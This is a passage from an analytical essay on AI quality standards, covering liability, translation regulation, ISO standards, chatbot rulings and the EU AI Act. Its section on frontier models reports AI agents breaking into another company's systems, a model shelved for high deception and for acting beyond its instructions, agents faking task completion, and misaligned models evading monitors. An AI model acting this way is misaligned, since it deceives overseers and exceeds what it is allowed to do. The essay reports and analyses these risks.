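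More incidents wouldn't prove that standards are slipping either, because companies are running more tests and looking harder for problems. For deployed AI, drift is therefore still mostly an analogy. The mechanism is plausible and firms have incentives to let standards slip, but the records don't yet show this happening over time in the way Vaughan documented at NASA.

### Releases of frontier models

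The developers of frontier models are under commercial pressure too. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was pausing some work over safety concerns, while Anthropic maintained that its safety measures were good enough to continue. Rasmussen would expect such rivals to move towards the boundary together.

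OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that by late September Anthropic had also reported slowing some training to improve safety.

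OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September, even though it was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. OpenAI also limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Releasing a model that has crossed a danger threshold is not necessarily drift, because the threshold can be meant to trigger extra protection. OpenAI says it added stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

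Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had described the model as state-of-the-art in professional work and software engineering, and would probably have released it if average quality were the only test.

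OpenAI held back an update that, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting its own actions. This is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety standards. But it is only one decision, and because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, it gave up less than it would have by holding back its only strong model. A strict rule against getting worse stops the kind of slide that Vaughan described, but it also allows as much deception as the previous model showed, which may already be too much.

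### A margin that depends on weak models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It bases this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

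Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

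A safety margin that comes from a model's lack of capability disappears as models improve. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 100,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. It then does harm once in ten million tasks. If its successor succeeds in half of its attempts, harm becomes 50 times as common, even if the successor attempts harm no more often and the safeguards are unchanged. The first model's low rate of harm therefore does not show that the safeguards would contain a more capable model.

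METR's first review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning, and such a warning is much less useful if experts can't agree on whether the threshold has been crossed.

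METR (2026) had also found in June that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So there is good evidence that agents misbehave to complete tasks, but little so far of misbehaviour that could lead to a catastrophe.

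### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

A firm that buys weak translations can usually learn from its mistakes. If the fork maker's manual is wrong, the company can reprint it, compensate customers and hire a translator next time. Some of the harm may be permanent, such as a rider's serious injury, but the company and its customers can still make a better choice afterwards. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, or escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the policy. This is one reason Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

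Translation errors also mostly add up one by one, so a firm can learn something useful about the rest of its manuals by checking a sample. But copies of a frontier model share the same flaws, and millions of them may be working at once. The safeguards can share those flaws too. Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance of being dangerously misaligned, and monitoring would stop 90% of the resulting disasters. If misalignment doesn't make the monitoring less effective, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. But if a misaligned model is also good at hiding from the monitor, so that monitoring stops only 10%, the chance is nine in 1,000.

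The adoption formula also can't be applied to a global catastrophe, because it requires a price for the loss. No market price exists, and no firm could pay for the damage. Even an invented price doesn't help much when the probability is so uncertain. If the loss is $10 trillion and the chance is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the expected loss is between $10 million and $10 billion. A developer could justify almost any decision by choosing a number from that range.

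Setting a limit on the risk and staying well below it would remove the need to put a price on it, but someone still has to measure the risk. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Rasmussen advised making the boundary visible so that people can work safely near it. The fork maker can do this by paying someone to check 1,500 conversations, but frontier developers don't yet know where their boundary is.

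## Laws, standards and rulings that set a minimum quality

A company that ignores other people's losses when it sets its own quality bar may need someone else to set a minimum. Governments, courts, standards bodies and unions have all tried. For the fork maker, their rules could take these forms:

| What the rule fixes | What the fork maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| The output | Publish no manual with a wrong tightening torque |
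| The process | Have a qualified translator review every manual |
| Disclosure | Tell readers that AI translated the manual |
| Access to a person | Let customers leave the chatbot for a human agent |
| Who pays for errors | Compensate riders injured by a wrong instruction |

Readers care most about the quality of the output, but that is the hardest thing to regulate. To find wrong torque values in a translated manual, an inspector would have to read the whole manual in both languages, which costs about as much as a proper review. Most rules therefore cover something easier to observe, such as whether the company hired a reviewer.

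### Human review of medical translations

The United States has an unusually direct rule on machine translation in health programmes. It was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, which bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulation in May 2024, and eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* gives its text as of July 2026.

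A hospital must take reasonable steps to help patients who speak little English, and the help must be free, accurate and timely. The hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. These conditions probably cover most documents about treatment.

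The rule requires accuracy and review, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum review time. A hospital could pay a translator to skim a leaflet and still tell patients the wrong dose. This would break the accuracy requirement, but the rule could be enforced only if somebody noticed the error.

According to Slator, HHS justified an earlier version of the rule by warning that automatic translation of medical documents could cause "very serious misunderstandings" and that output in some languages could be highly unreliable. Translation systems have improved a lot since then, but DeepL's confusion of increased sclerosis with multiple sclerosis is the kind of mistake HHS warned about.

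Limiting compulsory review to important text makes economic sense. Suppose 100 people order translations at the prices and error rates of the invented example. A serious error would cost 80 of them $100 each and the other 20 $5,000 each. Their total costs, including expected losses, would be:

| | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the error rates and chooses the cheaper option | $3,760 |
| Nobody can judge quality, so everyone buys raw output | $6,580 |
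| The law requires post-editing for everyone | $8,160 |

The universal rule is worse than no rule, even though nobody can judge quality. It saves each buyer with $5,000 at stake $141 but costs every other buyer $55, so it would be worthwhile only if the first group made up more than about 28% of buyers. A rule that required post-editing for just that group would achieve the $3,760 in the first row, provided the regulator could identify them. Section 1557 is an attempt at such a rule, based on what the text is for.

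A hospital also can't easily avoid the cost of review by leaving an important document in English, because it has to provide language help. This makes the rule safer for patients than a quality requirement alone, which might leave them with no translation, like the riders who lost their Slovene manual. But "reasonable steps" is a flexible standard, and HHS gives substantial weight to how important a communication is. A hospital that serves few Somali speakers would have a hard time justifying an untranslated consent form, but might be able to justify an untranslated newsletter.

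The cost of review per patient depends on how many patients read the text. A $60 review costs less than a cent per patient for a consent form given to 10,000 people, but the full $60 for one patient's discharge instructions, and that patient may have to wait for it. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the review has to happen "as soon as practicable". That might allow a hospital to hand over urgent instructions before reviewing them, although the regulation itself contains no such exception, and the patient could take the wrong dose before a correction arrives.

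The rule is less clear about AI that interprets speech. A hospital must offer a qualified interpreter when interpreting is required, and a qualified interpreter must follow ethical principles such as confidentiality. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that these requirements neither clearly include nor exclude AI. A person can review a translated leaflet before a patient reads it, but reviewing AI interpretation of a live conversation requires an interpreter to listen to all of it, and that interpreter could do the interpreting instead.

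The requirement for human review has survived several changes in federal policy. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation concerning gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and HHS (2026) said the same about the regulation's "core protections".

Policy for federal agencies has moved the other way. In April 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on helping people with limited English. In July it issued a memo encouraging other agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows and to save money with machine translation, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) notes that the government's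 own guide to translation technology still advises involving a human translator. The memo applies only to federal agencies, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains, so it doesn't release hospitals from their obligations.

In July 2026, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, a civil rights law from 1964. This liability covered practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. A hospital that uses poor translations to save money rarely intends to discriminate, so the change removes one possible ground for complaint. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI and that the Supreme Court had already stopped individuals from suing on this ground in 2001, so the change mainly limits what HHS itself can enforce.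 Section 1557's requirement for a human reviewer is unchanged.

### What a translation certificate covers

Outside health care, translation buyers can ask for a minimum standard in the contract. The two main options are ISO 17100, for human translation, and ISO 18587, for post-editing machine translation. Both are voluntary and set requirements for how the work is done.

Balbo explains in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* that the standard requires a second person to revise every translation. Revision means comparing the translation with the original to see whether it suits the agreed purpose. The standard also sets requirements for translators' competence and qualifications. Critics consider these too European and hard to meet in languages with few trained translators. The standard excludes post-edited machine translation, so an agency can't sell such work as conforming to ISO 17100, however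 good it is.

ISO 18587 covers full post-editing of machine translation, where the aim is a result comparable to human translation. It sets requirements for the process and for post-editors' competence. At the end, a project manager confirms that the job meets its specifications, which is a much weaker check than having a second translator compare the translation with the original. The standard covers light post-editing only in an annex that sets no requirements.

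ISO set no requirements for the translation systems themselves because they were changing too quickly. It also stated in 2017 that no system's output was equal to human translation, which is now doubtful for ordinary text. The case for a post-editor today is that someone has to find the occasional serious error, even if most of the draft is as good as a person's.

An agency that conforms to either standard promises to use qualified people and follow certain steps, but not to keep errors below a certain rate. The standards still help a fork maker that can't read Spanish, because an auditor can check for a reviser's invoice and corrections without reading the manual. That makes it riskier for an agency to sell raw output as expert work. The auditor is much less likely to notice that the reviser was tired, or skimmed the text because the agency paid too little.

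The buyer also has to order a service that the certificate covers, because an agency certified for human translation can sell raw machine output as a separate product. A company that sees the certificate on the agency's website and orders the cheapest option may get no human review.

ISO is revising both standards. DIN set 11 November 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft of ISO 18587. The draft's scope, in DIN's *Translation services* (2026), refers to "human post-editing" and drops the word "full". This could allow the standard to cover lighter correction, depending on the final requirements. The revision of ISO 17100 is at an earlier stage, and some people in the industry want to merge the two.

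Much of the debate is over whether post-editing counts as revision or as the first translation. If it is revision, one person is enough, but if it is translation, the logic of ISO 17100 requires a second person to check the post-editor's work.

Suppose 2% of post-edited manuals still contain a serious error, and a second check costs $30 per manual and catches two-thirds of these errors. The check removes about 1.3 errors per hundred manuals, so it is worth buying if an error costs more than $2,250. But the first person missed these errors, so they may be harder to find. If the second person catches only a third, an error has to cost more than $4,500. For a fork maker that loses $500 per error, the second check would cost more than it saves, so if a standard always required two people, the company would probably buy uncertified work.

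### An airline's chatbot

A court can let a firm choose its own methods but still make it pay when they fail. The best-known customer service example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for the lower bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said they couldn't, and Air Canada refused the refund.

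Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sets out what Moffatt had to prove to win a claim for negligent misrepresentation:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The airline had been negligent in providing it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, calling this "a remarkable submission". It said a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a customer gets it from a static page or a chatbot.

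The Air Canada ruling holds a chatbot to the same standard of reasonable care as other sources of company information, so a wrong answer isn't automatically negligent. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and Sookman thinks it might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system. If later courts accept that defence, reliability tests will have legal as well as commercial value, because a firm that had checked 1,500 conversations before launch could offer those checks as evidence of reasonable care.

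The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). An award that small does little to change a firm's choice if few people claim. Suppose a chatbot saves $2 per conversation and one misled customer in a hundred wins $650. Each misleading answer then costs $6.50 on average, so the chatbot pays for itself unless it misleads almost a third of customers. If every misled customer won $650, it would have to mislead fewer than one in 325. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada far more than the damages, but newspapers will stop covering such cases once they become common.

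The ruling is also weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, as National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether the developer of a faulty AI system owes anything to a customer who did not buy the system. Thompson compares this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp and the agency blaming the employer's training.

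The law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to at first hold companies liable for the mistakes of the AI they use, at least when consumers are harmed. This seems sensible, since an airline can test its chatbot and a passenger can't. But a company might try to avoid liability by warning customers that its chatbot makes mistakes. Sookman asks whether it would still be reasonable for a customer to rely on the chatbot's answer after such a warning. If courts decide it isn't, the warning could shift the loss to customers.

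### Disclosure and access to a person

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that exaggerate how good their AI is. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that the service performs that well. A company can still sell work that is cheaper and worse than an expert's, as long as it doesn't overstate the quality.

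Telling customers that they are talking to AI doesn't show them whether the system is right 60% or 99% of the time. In the market experiments by Erlei, Cau and colleagues, people chose better when they could see each system's accuracy. Disclosure can also deter people from using good AI, as in the loan-renewal experiment where sales fell by 80%. Customers may still have a right to know, but disclosure is a poor substitute for a quality standard.

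Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, gives customers the right to speak to a person and prevents companies from relying on automated systems alone. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, and gave them a year to adapt. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Speed is one of the few aspects of quality that a regulator can measure easily, but meeting the target doesn't ensure that the answers are correct.

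The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would require companies to disclose any use of AI at the start of a conversation. Customers could then ask to be transferred to a person in the United States.

AI can still save a company money when customers have a right to be transferred to a person. Suppose an AI conversation costs 50 cents and a human one costs $6. If 20% of customers ask for a person after starting with the AI, the average cost is $1.70. Using AI costs more than using only people if more than about 92% ask. The requirement that the person be in the United States would raise the cost and might not improve the answer.

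A right to reach a person is most useful to customers who know the AI has failed them. Moffatt would probably not have asked for a person, because the chatbot's answer seemed clear and helpful. The right therefore works best alongside liability for wrong answers. The person reached must also have the authority to help, which a rule that only requires transfers doesn't guarantee.

### Contracts for editors, writers and illustrators

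Few laws set a minimum quality for editing or illustration, so minimum standards come mostly from contracts. Journalists at the US news company Politico had an agreement that required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect their jobs. The agreement also required AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

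Politico published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The journalists' union challenged both in arbitration and won in late 2025. The arbitrator thought AI was clearly better for speed, but found that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match people on accuracy and accountability.

Unlike most customers, journalists can recognise bad reporting, and their union has a reason to pursue a complaint, but it also has a reason to object to AI that works well. A notice period is a reasonable compromise because it gives staff time to point out problems without banning the tool. Journalists at The Washington Post found the invented quotations in its AI podcasts only after the launch.

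Contracts can also prevent the pay cut that often comes with correcting a machine's draft. Under the 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, a studio that gave a writer an AI-generated script to work from could not use it to justify a lower fee for a rewrite. A similar clause for translators would stop agencies from paying half the usual rate for work that takes just as long. But if correcting a machine's draft took half as long, the clause would also stop clients from getting any of the saving.

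Freelance translators and illustrators rarely have such agreements, and US competition law generally prevents self-employed people from bargaining together over pay. They have to negotiate individually, as Harlequin's translators did. Authors have somewhat more leverage. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, offers model clauses that require an author's consent before a publisher uses AI to translate a book or design its cover. Bestselling authors can insist on these clauses, but first-time authors may have to accept a contract without them.

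Platforms mostly ask for disclosure. Since 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through its Kindle service to report AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they edited them heavily. When Amazon introduced the rule, it didn't show this information to shoppers, so they couldn't use it to choose a book. The rule also puts an unread machine translation in the same category as one an expert spent weeks correcting.

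### What European law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general law on AI quality, but its strictest requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and their developers to state how accurate they are, but it sets no minimum percentage. Article 14, which specifically mentions automation bias, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Firms that use these systems must give the people overseeing them the training and authority they need, although neither ensures that a reviewer will spot a rare error.

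Most work in the four trades falls outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration, where a decision can seriously affect someone's rights or livelihood. It doesn't include ordinary translation, copy-editing, advertising pictures or chatbots that process returns. An AI system that assessed job applicants in interviews would probably count as high-risk. Even in the listed areas, preparatory work can be exempt, and the Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example.

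This leaves out some dangerous mistakes. A wrong torque value in a manual can injure a rider, even though the system that translated the manual isn't classed as high-risk. But covering all translation systems would impose the same paperwork on a tool that translates restaurant menus, and its developer might withdraw it.

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In early 2026, the European Parliament and the Council both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

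The transparency duty for chatbots kept its original date of August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Firms must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news publisher can therefore avoid the label by paying an editor, which gives it a small incentive to check the text, or at least to claim that somebody did.

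Ordinary product law matters more to the fork maker than the AI Act. EU safety rules generally require consumer products to come with instructions in a language buyers easily understand, and each country decides which language that is. Selling forks in Slovenia with only an English manual may therefore be illegal. These rules prevent the worst alternative, which is having no Slovene manual, but they let the company use AI instead of an expert to produce one.

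New EU product liability rules also apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured rider has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Bad instructions can make a product defective. The rules cover injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. In the invented example, post-editing became the company's cheapest option once about one in five injured readers could recover their losses. If the new rules raise the share who recover above that, the company will have its own financial reason to pay a post-editor.
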